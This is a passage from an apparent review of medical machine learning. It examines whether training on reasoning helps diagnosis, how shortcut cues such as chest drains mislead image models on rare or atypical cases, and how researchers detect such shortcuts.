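If a final answer alone teaches a model too little, developers can also train it on a rationale explaining why the answer is right. According to the methods review *Medical Reasoning in the Era of LLMs* (2025), supervised fine-tuning on rationales moves models from surface pattern matching to step-by-step medical reasoning, although unchecked rationales can be fluent but illogical. Earlier results were mixed. Med-R1 did slightly better when it wrote no reasoning, and in Berger's comparison the best answer format depended on the model and the score.

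In *Does Self-Rationalization Improve Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, Ross, Peters and Marasović (2022) tested the idea directly on everyday language by training over 700 small models. In one task, a model had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. The training data contained false cues, such as the word "nobody", which tended to appear in contradictions. The researchers therefore also tested the models on a hard subset in which such cues point to the wrong answer.

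With 1,000 training examples, human-written rationales raised one model's accuracy on the hard subset from 73.8% to 75.9%. Rationales shuffled between examples lowered it to 71.3%, so the content seems to have mattered, though the margins of error are wide. With larger training sets, rationales tended to make most models rely on the cues more. All the models gave the label before the rationale, so writing a rationale after the label does not by itself remove a shortcut.

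### Predicting dementia

The most systematic medical comparison is *Rethinking Synthetic Rationale Supervision for Disease Prediction* by Su, Li and colleagues (2026), a different group from the developers of GMAI-VL-R1. They trained models to predict from a person's medical history whether that person would be diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease or a related dementia within five years. The data covered 42,566 people from UK Biobank, a large British health study. Of these, 8,802 later developed dementia, and the other 33,764 were controls of similar age and sex. For people who developed dementia, the histories stopped at least a year before the diagnosis. The average history had only 17.7 entries out of 1,167 possible ones.

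GPT-5.4 wrote the rationales for the training records, with the correct outcome in its prompt. The researchers then trained models to write either the label alone or the label preceded by a paragraph of free reasoning or by three steps of reasoning. They combined these three formats with three training set sizes, four learning rates, two base models and seven ways of sampling the output, for a total of 504 configurations. They tested every configuration on the same 853 people.

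| Training target | Mean AUROC | Best AUROC | Mean F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label only | 0.734 | 0.849 | 0.332 |
| Free reasoning, then label | 0.604 | 0.698 | 0.284 |
| Three steps, then label | 0.592 | 0.693 | 0.291 |

Even the best configuration that reasoned first did worse than the median labels-only configuration (AUROC 0.755). More data widened the gap. Increasing the training set from about 1,500 to 15,300 examples raised the AUROC by 0.065 with labels only and by 0.030 with free reasoning. Using Qwen3-8B, a base model built for reasoning, didn't help either. It beat Qwen2.5-7B when both learned labels only, but did worse when both learned to reason first.

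The 504 configurations are not fully independent, because they come from only 72 training runs, each sampled in seven ways. The gap in F1 is also much smaller than the gap in AUROC. One possible reason is that a model that has just written a conclusion gives the matching label a probability close to 1, and such extreme scores are poor for ranking patients. Averaging the scores from several rationales per patient might recover some of the lost AUROC.

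In a smaller check on heart disease and stroke, the labels-only model ranked patients better than the model trained with reasoning first (AUROC 0.669 versus 0.632). But at the usual cut-off, the labels-only model found only 2.9% of the cases, while the reasoning model found 12.3%.

### Was the reasoning bad?

A clinical expert rated a sample of the rationales for logic, medical correctness, relevance to dementia and fidelity to the record. Average scores ranged from 7.00 to 8.67, apparently out of 10, and the expert found no invented patient evidence. These ratings make the simplest explanation, poor rationales, less likely.

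Su and colleagues also put five worked examples, each with a history, reasoning and a probability, into the prompts of untrained models. Mean AUROC rose to 0.648, from 0.552 with no examples and 0.563 when the models had to reason without examples. The researchers conclude that the reasoning carries useful information, which is plausible, but they didn't test the same examples without the reasoning, so the histories and probabilities alone might explain the gain.

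The most informative experiment kept the free reasoning word for word and changed only its position.

| Training target | AUROC, Qwen2.5-7B | AUROC, Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Label only | 0.782 | 0.771 |
| Reasoning, then label | 0.738 | 0.676 |
| Label, then reasoning | 0.814 | 0.788 |

Putting the label first restored performance in both models, which rules out bad content as the main cause. It also rules out the idea that the label gets lost among the rationale's many words, since both orders contain the same words.

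### Reasoning written with the answer in hand

Su and colleagues trace the problem to how GPT-5.4 wrote the rationales. One training record describes a man with an alcohol-related disorder at 58, epilepsy at 62, depression at 69, low scores on a reasoning test at 70 and disease of the brain's blood vessels at 73. He developed dementia, so his label is 1. The three-step rationale, which comes before the label, lists several of these events, describes his risk as high and concludes that the record supports a dementia diagnosis within five years. If the same man had stayed well, GPT-5.4 would have been instructed to explain why his risk looked low.

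For a record *x*, rationale *r* and label *y*, the two orders split the training loss differently:

Reasoning first: −log *p*(*r* | *x*) − log *p*(*y* | *x*, *r*)

Label first: −log *p*(*y* | *x*) − log *p*(*r* | *x*, *y*)

When the reasoning comes first, the model can make the second term very small during training by copying the conclusion of *r* and ignoring the record. In use, it has to write *r* without knowing the outcome, and its label then follows from a rationale that may be wrong. When the label comes first, the model has to predict *y* from the record both in training and in use. If this account is right, the rationale is itself a shortcut, because it predicts the label in training but becomes unreliable in use.

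The errors fit this account. The best model with free reasoning raised 86 false alarms and missed 112 cases, while the best labels-only model raised 26 and missed 98. The reasoning model often flagged healthy people for smoking, high body weight or weak test scores, which are plausible grounds for concern but also common among people who stay well. It also dismissed some true cases because their records contained no dementia code. The histories stopped before the first dementia diagnosis, so nobody's record contained such a code, and its absence could not separate the two groups. The model had probably learned this reason from GPT-5.4, which gave it for label 0.

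Su and colleagues varied the order but not the hindsight, because they did not train a model on reasoning written without knowledge of the answer. Peng, Chen and colleagues (2026) come closer to testing hindsight in *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation*, though not in medicine. Qwen3-8B's score on competition mathematics fell from 70.0% to 33.3% after they trained it on reasoning that a larger model had written to fit known answers. They attribute the drop partly to the training data, which contained little comparable mathematics. When they told the larger model to hide the answer until the end, the score was only slightly higher, at 35.0%.

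In a separate comparison on open-ended questions, models scored 45.2 when trained on reasoning written without access to the answer and 44.0 when trained on reasoning written with it. Access to the answer therefore did little harm on these questions. Peng and colleagues did not report the same comparison for mathematics, where the harm might be greater.

### Exam questions, where reasoning helped

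Ferrazzi, Soroa and Agerri (2025), in *Multilingual Medical Reasoning for Question Answering with Large Language Models*, also gave the correct answer to the model that wrote their rationales and put the reasoning first, but their models improved. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on exam questions in English, Italian and Spanish and tested it on three collections in all three languages.

| Training target | Average of nine tests | MedQA, English | MedMCQA, English |
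|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 51.6% | 59.6% | 55.2% |
| Reasoning, then answer | 54.3% | 67.4% | 55.0% |
| Reasoning based on Wikipedia, then answer | 56.7% | 69.8% | 58.8% |
| The same, trained on all three languages together | 57.6% | 71.6% | 59.0% |

Training on reasoning written without Wikipedia added 7.8 points on the English MedQA questions but almost nothing on MedMCQA, a set of Indian exam questions, in any language. Adding Wikipedia articles raised the average by another 2.4 points, so some of the benefit came from medical facts in the rationales. Eleven doctors reviewed 75 answers from the team's best model and found that its main weakness was limited medical knowledge.

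The results probably differ from those of the dementia study because the tasks differ. The facts in an exam question usually determine its answer, so a rationale written in hindsight can still contain an argument that works without hindsight, whereas a medical history at 74 does not determine whether someone will have dementia at 79. Ferrazzi and colleagues also prompted the writing model to explore other options before concluding, which may have made its reasoning less one-sided. But they measured only accuracy and did not remove any cues from the questions, so the gains don't show that the models relied less on shortcuts.

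### Learning the form of an answer

Models can also overfit to the form of their training examples. In *Single Answer Is Not Enough*, Taveekitworachai, Pongjirapat and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B to answer with a multiple-choice letter, a short text or a ranked list of possibilities, as doctors do when they consider several diagnoses. A larger model wrote the SFT rationales without seeing the answers, and the researchers kept only the rationales that reached the correct answer. The table gives average accuracy over four collections of medical questions. In the last column, a list is scored as correct if the right answer appears anywhere in it.

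| Training | Multiple choice | Short answer | Ranked list |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.43% | 43.19% | 39.96% |
| SFT on multiple choice | 39.60% | 48.04% | 57.65% |
| SFT on ranked lists | 10.68% | 1.15% | 48.91% |
| RL on multiple choice | 39.34% | 46.33% | 40.06% |
| RL on ranked lists (best variant on short answers) | 20.49% | 30.36% | 60.90% |

The model trained by SFT on lists retained its medical knowledge, but it kept writing lists when asked for a single answer, and the scoring software could not read them. Taveekitworachai and colleagues conclude that RL is more robust to a change of format. That holds for training on lists, but with training on multiple choice, the SFT model did at least as well as the RL model in every column. That SFT model's list score needs some caution, because its lists averaged 142 items, many of them repeated. A model trained by RL on short answers also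 handled the change of format badly, scoring only 3.59% on lists.

The content of reasoning can become a template too. In *Proactive Reasoning-with-Retrieval Framework for Medical Multimodal Large Language Models*, Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained a vision-language model to search a medical knowledge base while it reasoned. They used RL first on text questions, then on questions with images. For comparison, they replaced the first stage with SFT on one of two public collections of medical reasoning.

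Wang and colleagues tested the trained models on 824 questions about echocardiography (ultrasound of the heart), which made up less than 2% of the training images. The model with two stages of RL scored 51.1%. The versions that began with SFT scored 39.7% and 39.8%, slightly below the untrained model's 40.4%. They suggest that SFT made the model "overfit reasoning templates" without understanding the medicine.

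They did not test that explanation separately, and another is at least as likely. The model could search whenever it needed more information, and RL rewarded searches that led to a correct answer. If the public rationales contained no searches, SFT would have taught the model to reason without looking anything up. Researchers disagree about how much SFT on rationales teaches beyond form. *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* cites a study in which training on just ten examples with corrupted content substantially improved reasoning, and other work that found SFT does expand what models can do.

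### From dementia to rare diseases

Su's result applies only loosely to rare diseases. Dementia is common, and people who developed it made up a fifth of the data. The models also had to forecast a yes-or-no outcome, whereas a model for rare diseases has to pick one disease out of thousands, often from findings that point to it fairly clearly. That makes rare-disease diagnosis more like the exam questions on which reasoning helped. Ross's results also suggest that rationales help most when examples are few, and even Su's smallest training set had 1,533 records, far more than exist for most rare diseases.

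Hindsight could still be a bigger problem with rare diseases. Developers can avoid it by having a teacher model diagnose each case without help and keeping only the rationales that reach the correct diagnosis. But if the teacher names the disease in only 1% of attempts, 20 attempts per case will produce a correct rationale for just 18% of such cases, so the filter removes mostly hard cases. To keep those cases, developers have to give the teacher the answer or other help, so the reasoning about the rarest diseases is the most likely to depend on hindsight.

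Training may still help despite this. The reasoning in DermCase came from published reports that contained the diagnosis, and SFT on those cases still more than doubled MedGemma-4B's accuracy. The comparison was with the model before SFT, not with one trained on labels alone, so it doesn't show whether the reasoning helped or hurt.

To test this on rare diseases, researchers would need to train copies of one base model on the same cases with four different targets: the diagnosis alone, reasoning written without the answer followed by the diagnosis, reasoning written with the answer followed by the diagnosis, and the diagnosis followed by reasoning written with the answer. Doctors could write the reasoning for cases that the teacher model cannot solve, so that the filter doesn't remove them. As in the proposed comparison of SFT with RL, the researchers should plant a cue to measure reliance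 on shortcuts and report results by the number of training cases per disease. If hindsight is the problem, reasoning written without the answer should do better than reasoning written with it when both come before the diagnosis, and putting the diagnosis first should shrink the difference.

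## Do shortcuts explain the failures on rare conditions?

Shortcuts explain some failures on uncommon cases. The best evidence concerns unusual forms of common conditions, such as an untreated collapsed lung. There is much less evidence for rare diseases. A model will miss a rare disease whether it relies on a false cue or was trained on too few cases, and hardly any experiments could distinguish between these causes.

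### A rule that is right 98% of the time

Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that lets out the trapped air. Suppose a training set of 10,000 X-rays looks like this:

| | Drain | No drain | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung | 900 | 100 | 1,000 |
| No collapsed lung | 90 | 8,910 | 9,000 |

The rule "drain means collapsed lung" classifies 9,810 images correctly, an accuracy of 98.1%. But it misses all 100 collapsed lungs in patients without a drain, who most need a diagnosis. A model that ignored drains and judged the lung with 95% accuracy would find most of these patients and still score lower overall.

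If we add ten patients who have no drains and whose lungs collapsed because of a rare disease, the rule misses all ten, but its accuracy falls by only about 0.1 points, to 98.0%.

Training lowers the loss rather than the number of mistakes, and the loss penalises confident mistakes heavily. Suppose a model can detect only whether a patient has a drain. If the ten rare cases are left out, its loss is lowest when it gives every patient without a drain a 1.1% probability of a collapsed lung. The 100 untreated patients then account for just over half of the total loss, so getting them right would lower it substantially. Adding the ten rare cases raises the average loss by only about 5%, so correcting the rule to fit them would have little effect.

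### Memorising the exceptions

A large model can keep relying on a shortcut and still reduce its training loss on the exceptions by memorising them one by one. Sagawa, Raghunathan and colleagues studied this with photographs and simulated data in *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020). In one task, networks had to recognise blond hair in portraits of celebrities, and few of the blond people were men. The researchers gave uncommon groups more weight in training, a standard remedy. The smallest network misclassified 25.6% of new images from the group it handled worst. The largest networks classified every training image correctly, including those of blond men, but their error rate on new images from the worst group exceeded 60%.

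Their explanation depends on how many cases a model has to memorise under each strategy. In the chest-drain example, a model that keeps the rule has to memorise 190 exceptions: the 100 untreated patients and the 90 who have a drain for some other reason. A model that diagnoses from the lung itself with 95% accuracy has to memorise 500. If training favours the solution that needs the least memorising, the model will keep the rule, since the ten rare cases only raise its count to 200. With 99% accuracy, diagnosing from the lung would leave only about 100 cases to memorise, and training would favour that instead. On this account, a model is most likely to rely on a shortcut when the disease is hard to see and the cue is easy to see.

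Sagawa and colleagues prove a version of this for linear models with enough parameters to fit every training case. Training then leads towards the solution with the smallest weights *w*, and each memorised case adds to their size. With *n* training cases, of which *m* contradict the cue:

Using the cue: a solution exists with ‖*w*‖² ≤ *a* + *b* × *m*

Using the disease: every solution has ‖*w*‖² ≥ *c* × *n*

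Here *a*, *b* and *c* are positive constants. If *m* is small enough compared with *n*, relying on the cue gives smaller weights. The theorem guarantees an error rate of at least two-thirds on the worst group, but only if no more than one case in 2,001 contradicts the cue. In the drain example, about one case in 53 does, so the guarantee doesn't apply, although the researchers saw the same pattern in simulations with one in ten.

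In their proof, memorising one case barely changes the model's answer for any other case. Feldman's argument that memorising rare cases can help assumes that it improves the model's answers for similar cases, so the two results concern different kinds of memorising.

Later work has narrowed what the theory implies about large models. *Spurious Correlations in High Dimensional Regression* (2025) notes that larger models did worse when training gave minority groups extra weight. Without that weighting, both small and large models did badly on the worst group, as Sagawa and colleagues had also found. Developers who don't know which cases are the exceptions can't weight them, so the theory gives them no reason to expect a smaller model to do better.

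The most useful result for separating shortcuts from scarcity comes from an experiment by Sagawa and colleagues. They cut every group of portraits to the size of the smallest group, blond men, which left 3.4% of the images. A large network trained on these had an error rate of 15.1% on the group it classified least accurately. The number of blond men in training had not changed, so a shortage of them can't explain the earlier failure. But the training set still had more than a thousand images of blond men, far more than the number of cases available for most rare diseases.

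### Untreated lungs and other hidden subgroups

The chest-drain problem exists in real data. In *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019) examined a DenseNet-121 trained on the NIH's chest X-rays. A radiologist reviewing the model's errors noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the drains in the test set and found that 80% of the collapsed lungs had one.

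| Collapsed lungs | AUROC | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|
| With a drain | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 0.60 |
| All | 0.87 | |

The failure didn't show in the overall score because most of the cases were easy. *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP* (2026) cites a later study that found the same pattern in Stanford's X-rays.

The gap alone does not prove that the model relied on chest drains. Untreated collapsed lungs were also less common in the data, and the collapses may be smaller or less reliably labelled. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues list few cases, subtle signs, wrong labels and false cues as possible reasons why a model does badly on a hidden subgroup.

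Li, Dapamede and colleagues (2025), in *Feature Quality and Adaptability of Medical Foundation Models*, came closer to isolating the drain's effect by comparing collapses of similar size. They trained a simple classifier on the features of each of eight pretrained image models, six of them medical. About a quarter of the 2,379 collapsed lungs in their data had no drain, so the classifiers had hundreds of untreated examples to learn from. Among the smallest collapses, the best classifier found 96.7% of those with a drain, but none of the eight did better than guessing on those without one.

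The drain itself is the most likely reason for the difference in detection, because the small collapses with a drain don't seem to have been easier to see. When the researchers trained models to outline the collapsed area, even the best one did poorly, and it did slightly worse on images with a drain (an overlap score of 0.248, where 1 is perfect) than on those without (0.308).

Fine-tuning the whole model, rather than just the classifier, raised detection of small untreated collapses to 72.0% in the best case. The link between drains and disease in the training images stayed the same, so in this study fine-tuning reduced the harm from a shortcut rather than causing it.

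*Slicing Through Bias* (2024) went further by balancing the distribution of drains. Models detected collapsed lungs significantly better in one sex than in the other under the natural distribution, but the difference was no longer significant after balancing. This is good evidence that drains caused much of the gap, though a difference too small to detect may remain.

Models can also do badly on a subgroup without any known shortcut cue. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tested a hip fracture model that found 98.1% of all fractures but only 90.0% of subtle ones and 91.1% of cervical ones, which are breaks in the narrow neck of the thigh bone. Cervical fractures made up 81 of the 643 cases. The rarest location had only 29 cases, yet the model found 95.7% of them. A second model, trained to separate normal from abnormal limb X-rays, did best on images with metal implants (AUROC 0.98), although these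 made up only 11% of the cases. It did worst on worn joints (0.76), which made up 43%. Worn joints are hard to see, and only 60% of them were originally labelled abnormal. The number of examples is therefore a poor guide to accuracy unless the signs are equally visible and the labels equally good.

The causes are often hard to separate. Tang, Seah and colleagues (2023), in *Analysis of Line and Tube Detection Performance*, tested a commercial model that judges whether tubes and catheters are in the right place. Among central venous catheters, it did worst on those inserted through the arm. The researchers, several of whom worked for the model's developer, suggest that these catheters are thinner and that the training data included many tips near the heart but few elsewhere. If so, the signs were subtle, examples of unusual positions were scarce, and the model had learned to favor the usual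 position, but the study can't show how much each of these contributed.

Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) write in *ViCoR* that unusual combinations of common diseases can also form hidden subgroups. They argue that vision-language models fail on such cases because strong text cues keep the models from learning to use the image.

### Misleading cues and accidental ones

Models do worse on an untreated lung because it lacks the usual cue. Shortcuts can also affect a rare case if it carries the cue of a common disease, or if the few training examples of the rare disease share an accidental cue.

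If a patient with a rare lung disease has a chest drain, for example, a model that relies on drains to detect collapsed lungs would predict a collapsed lung. *RoentMod* (2025) offers indirect evidence for this kind of error. Its image generator adds a single finding to an X-ray that showed none, and in every diagnostic model tested, this changed the predictions for all other findings. Adding edema (fluid in the lungs), for instance, changed the predicted probability of a hernia. The effect was smallest in the Ark+ model, but adding a lung mass still raised its predictions for every other finding.

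Some of these changes may be reasonable, because certain findings tend to occur together. The generator may also alter more of the image than intended. The experiment shows that one finding can raise the predicted probability of another, but it doesn't show that a model then overlooks a rare disease. To test that, researchers would have to add a common disease's cue to X-rays of patients with a rare disease and count how many diagnoses change.

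Accidental cues arise from small numbers. Hackstein and Bender (2025), in *Imbalanced Classification through the Lens of Spurious Correlations*, consider a feature that appears in half of all images and has nothing to do with the disease. The probability that *n* examples of the disease all have it, or all lack it, is

2 × (1/2)^*n* = 2^(1 − *n*)

If a feature appears in half of all images, the probability that five examples all have it or all lack it is 6.25%. With ten examples, the probability is 0.2%. An image has many such features. Among 1,000 independent ones, we would expect about 63 to be the same in all five examples, about two in all ten and almost certainly none in all 20.

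Images of other patients can expose most of these coincidences, because half of those images have the feature too. They can't expose a cue that hardly ever appears elsewhere, such as the lettering of a particular journal. All five examples would almost never share such a cue by chance, but they easily will if they come from the same place. The source of the images therefore matters at least as much as their number.

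Hackstein and Bender also tested the idea on images of lymph node tissue from which they had removed the known link between hospital and diagnosis. The smaller class had 100 or 200 examples, and the larger had ten times as many. To correct for false cues, they altered images until the classifier changed its answer, had a second model supply the right label, and trained on the result. This raised the F1 score from 87.8% to 92.0% with 100 examples, but only from 92.7% to 93.6% with 200.

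The correction helped more when there were fewer examples, which suggests that scarcity and shortcuts combine to cause the failures. But doubling the number of examples without the correction helped about as much. The correction also added 1,000 altered images labeled by a model trained on plentiful data, so some of its benefit may have come from this extra information rather than from removing cues.

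### Conditions absent from the training data

A model cannot learn an accidental cue for a disease that is absent from its training data, and it can miss that disease without using any shortcut. Shi, Malhi and colleagues (2021), in *CheXseen*, trained a network on Stanford X-rays that showed either no disease or only one or more of three common findings. They left out every image with any of six other findings, including fractures and collapsed lungs. When one of the six appeared alone, the network tended to classify the image as "no disease".

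The network's internal features still contained most of the information needed to recognise the six unfamiliar findings. The researchers trained a simple classifier on those features, using labels for 200 X-ray studies, to detect whether any of the six was present. It reached an AUROC of 0.870, compared with 0.875 for the features of a network trained on all the findings. A small number of labelled cases was therefore enough to correct much of the failure. But none of the six findings is rare in hospitals, and they often occur with the three familiar ones, which may have made the classifier's task easier.

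Some diseases that a model wasn't trained on are much easier for it to detect than others. *Deep Learning for Distinguishing Normal versus Abnormal Chest Radiographs* (2020) tested a model on two diseases that were new to it. Its AUROC was 0.95 and 0.97 on two sets of tuberculosis cases, but only 0.68 and 0.65 on two sets of COVID-19 cases. Tuberculosis often leaves obvious marks on an X-ray, while some people with COVID-19 have no such marks. A model that only separates normal from abnormal also cannot distinguish COVID-19 from other lung diseases.

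A model's confidence is no safeguard either. In *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a classifier of surgical instruments gave an average probability of 79% when it identified a grasper in familiar kinds of image, but 94% when it answered "grasper" on images from an unfamiliar dataset. This overconfidence does not show that the classifier used a false cue, because the unfamiliar instruments may have looked more like graspers than like any other class it was trained on.

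### Cue reliance and disease frequency in the same model

Many studies show that accuracy falls as conditions become rarer. In the *CXR-LT 2026 Challenge* (2026), every team's model did worse on findings present in fewer than 1% of X-rays than on common ones. *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) tested eight small open language models and found that their first suggestion was right in about 40% of cases of the less rare diseases, but in 5% or fewer of the rarest. When each disease counted equally, regardless of how many cases it had, the fall was only two- to sixfold.

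Medical training made little difference in that paper's one controlled comparison, where the medical model scored one point below its general counterpart. A much larger general model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, scored 18.6% on the rarest diseases, and 22.4% with reasoning. Performance on rare conditions also drops in models without diagnostic fine-tuning, such as DeepSeek-R1 in the comparison by Jiang and colleagues, so shortcuts learned during that fine-tuning can't be the main cause of the drop.

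To find out how much shortcuts contribute to failures on rare conditions, researchers would have to measure both a model's reliance on a cue and its accuracy by disease frequency. No medical study from 2025 or 2026 seems to have done so. The nearest equivalent, *Shortcut-Resistant CAM Distillation for Long-Tailed Recognition* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), uses everyday photographs. It compares a network trained on equal numbers of images per class with one trained on a long-tailed version of the same collection. For each test image, it compares heat maps of the regions that contributed most to each network's prediction.

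The maps were very similar for common classes and much less similar for rare ones. In one example, a network trained on long-tailed data identified a speedboat mainly from the sea around it. The researchers interpret the difference as greater reliance on shortcuts, but acknowledge that the maps could also differ because the network confuses similar classes. A network that has seen too few speedboats to learn their shape might produce the same kind of map, so the measure does not reliably distinguish reliance on shortcuts from a lack of training examples.

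They then trained networks to base their answers for rare classes on more compact regions, like those the networks used for common classes. The next table shows the effect on a different collection, ImageNet-LT, for two existing training methods. Common classes have more than 100 training images and rare ones fewer than 20.

| Training | Common classes | Rare classes | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
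| BCL, from scratch | 65.8% | 36.3% | 29.6 |
| BCL with the correction | 66.3% | 39.6% | 26.7 |
| LIFT, fine-tuned from CLIP | 79.7% | 72.8% | 6.9 |
| LIFT with the correction | 80.4% | 75.2% | 5.2 |

The correction closed about a tenth of the gap for the network trained from scratch and a quarter of it for the fine-tuned one. Shortcuts may explain more of the gap than that, because the correction probably doesn't remove all of them. The difference between the two methods is much larger. CLIP was trained on a huge number of captioned images before fine-tuning, and it could probably already recognize many of the rare classes. This fits the scarcity view, although the two methods also used different types of network.

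### How to separate shortcuts from scarcity

The experiment proposed earlier for comparing SFT with RL changes the link between a cue and a common disease. To separate shortcuts from scarcity, researchers would also have to change the number of rare cases. They could fine-tune copies of one base model on four sets of X-rays. In two sets, a drain usually accompanies a common disease and is missing from the rare one. In the other two, drains are equally frequent in both. Each pair has one set with 10 cases of the rare disease and one with 100. These invented figures show the share of new rare cases that the models might find:

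| If the main cause is | 10 cases, drains linked | 10 cases, drains balanced | 100 cases, drains linked | 100 cases, drains balanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortcuts | 20% | 60% | 25% | 65% |
| Scarcity | 20% | 22% | 60% | 62% |
| Both | 20% | 35% | 40% | 75% |

If shortcuts cause the failures, balancing the drains should help even when there are only ten rare cases. If scarcity causes them, adding cases should help a great deal and balancing should hardly matter. If both contribute, each change should help, and making both should help most.

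Part of this design already exists in *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026), which uses labels for drains in two public collections to build training sets where 75% of the collapsed lungs have a drain. Researchers would still have to add a rare disease and vary its number of cases. They should keep the total number of images the same in all four sets, so that balancing the drains does not also change the amount of training data.

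Editing individual images would provide a further check. If digitally adding or removing a drain on an X-ray changes whether the model recognises the rare disease, the model is using the drain. If it misses the disease either way, and a model trained on balanced data misses it too, a scarcity of training examples is the more likely explanation.

Researchers also need to choose the source of the extra rare cases carefully. Ninety more cases from ten hospitals would give the model more examples of the disease, but they would also make any accidental cue shared by the first ten cases less reliable, so either change could explain an improvement. The same doubt applies to the gains that Liu and colleagues achieved by training on thousands of skin cases from 45 journals. Researchers could resolve it by training one model with extra cases from the original hospital and another with the same number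 from several other hospitals. If only the varied cases help, the first ten cases probably shared a misleading cue or showed too few forms of the disease, and editing the suspected cue could show which.

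## How shortcuts are detected, and what each test misses

Researchers can edit a cue only if they already suspect it, so some detection methods search the training data for likely cues. Others test whether a trained model relies on a particular cue. All of these methods compare groups of cases, so they work worst for diseases with few cases.

### Auditing the data before training

A cue can become a shortcut only if it predicts the diagnosis and a model can recognise it. Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, measure both properties for every attribute that a dataset records, such as the patient's age or the year of the image. Johns Hopkins University developed their tool, G-AUDIT, with the US Food and Drug Administration, as ICT&Health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) reported in July. It works in three steps:

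1. Calculate the attribute's utility, which is how much knowing the attribute *A* reduces uncertainty about the diagnosis *Y*: utility = *H*(*Y*) − *H*(*Y* | *A*). Here *H* is entropy, a standard measure of uncertainty. After scaling, 0 means that the attribute gives no information about the diagnosis, and 1 means that it settles it.
2. Train a network to predict the attribute from the image, and test it on images left out of its training. The attribute's detectability is how much these predictions reveal about its true value. Because a disease changes the image, the network might infer the attribute from the disease. To prevent this, the researchers train a separate network for each diagnosis.
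3. Rank the attributes. Those that score high on both measures are the likeliest shortcuts.

The researchers tried this on ISIC 2019, a collection of 25,331 skin images, with each lesion classed as benign or malignant.

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the image | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Original image width | 0.048 | 0.865 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
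| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

Year and image size probably indicate the camera or the clinic. The networks could recognise an image's original size even after the researchers had resized all the images to the same dimensions, so other traces of the equipment must have remained. A model might still use age as a shortcut, although age looks fairly safe in this test. The networks had to place patients in one of 18 five-year bands, and a model that could only distinguish old patients from young ones would score low on that task.

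To estimate the possible harm, Drenkow and colleagues added an easily recognised artificial mark to the images. They varied how often the mark agreed with the diagnosis in training, then tested the models on images where it always indicated the wrong diagnosis. When the mark was as informative as the year or image size, the AUROC fell by about 0.2. This is close to a worst case, since real cues are harder to recognise and seldom reverse completely.

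G-AUDIT can check only attributes that someone recorded, so it can't flag rulers if nobody noted which photographs contain one. An expert also has to decide whether a flagged attribute is a flaw or legitimate evidence. In intensive care records, for example, many of the most detectable attributes were gaps in the data, such as a temperature that nobody had entered.

Ranking cues by utility can also miss a cue for a rare disease. Suppose 10 of 10,000 images show a rare disease, two common diseases share the rest equally, and a clinic's logo appears on all ten rare images and no others. The logo identifies the rare disease perfectly, but it removes only about 0.011 of the roughly 1 bit of uncertainty about the diagnosis, so it would rank near the bottom. Auditing each disease separately against all the others would solve this, but the network would then have only ten examples of the logo to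 learn from.

Developers can also search for a property that nobody recorded, if they can create it artificially. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, split 46,894 normal chest X-rays at random and changed the contrast or sharpness of one half. A network trained to tell the halves apart could learn only that change. It scored near chance on COVID-19 X-rays collected without such a difference, and perfectly once the researchers added one.

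On COVIDx, a public COVID-19 collection, these detectors separated positive from negative images with an AUROC of 0.84 for sharpness and 0.81 for contrast. On three other collections they scored between 0.45 and 0.56. A diagnostic model trained on COVIDx scored 1.00 on COVIDx test images and about 0.6 elsewhere. Each detector finds only the property it was trained to find, so a developer needs a new one for each suspected shortcut. The detectors also separated computer-generated normal X-rays from real ones, mostly by contrast. If a developer added computer-generated images to a rare class, a diagnostic model could learn to use contrast as a cue for the disease.

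### Varying how much a model encodes age

An audit shows that a shortcut is available, not that a model uses it. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing*, tested for use by changing the model itself:

1. They trained a network with two outputs, one for the disease and one for the patient's age. By strengthening or reversing the training signal from the age output, they made the shared features contain more or less information about age. They used 25 settings and trained five models with each.
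2. For every model, they measured how accurately a simple predictor could read age from the features.
3. They measured unfairness as the rate at which the model's detection and false-alarm rates changed with age.
4. They tested whether models with more information about age were also less fair. If so, age was acting as a shortcut.

The tests for pleural effusion used the original NIH X-rays and two altered selections, one with a larger age difference between patients with and without the condition and one with almost none. Another test examined a model that diagnoses skin conditions. In the table, a positive correlation means that more age information was associated with more unfairness.

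| Condition and data | Difference in average age | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original | 3.1 years | 0.22 |
| Effusion, biased selection | 11.2 years | 0.67 |
| Effusion, balanced selection | Almost none | −0.12 (not significant) |
| Acne | 18.6 years | 0.18 (not significant) |

The effusion results show that finding age encoded in a model isn't enough to identify a shortcut. Among models that encoded age about equally well, performance differed by 1.6% per decade of life after training on the balanced selection and by 47% after training on the biased one.

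Patients with acne were much younger than the others, and the model encoded age strongly and missed more acne in older patients. This suggested that it used age as a shortcut, but changing the amount of age information did not reliably change the unfairness. Brown and colleagues suggest that acne may look different in older patients, that the data may include too few of them, or that their labels may be worse. The model would then be failing on an unusual form of a common condition without using age as a shortcut. The evidence against a shortcut is weak, though, because the correlation for acne (0.18, *p* = 0.07) is close to the one for effusion (0.22, *p* = 0.02), which they count as a shortcut.

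The test works only if the attribute was recorded, and it doesn't measure how much harm the shortcut does. It can also mislead when a subgroup is small, because the measure of unfairness is then unstable.

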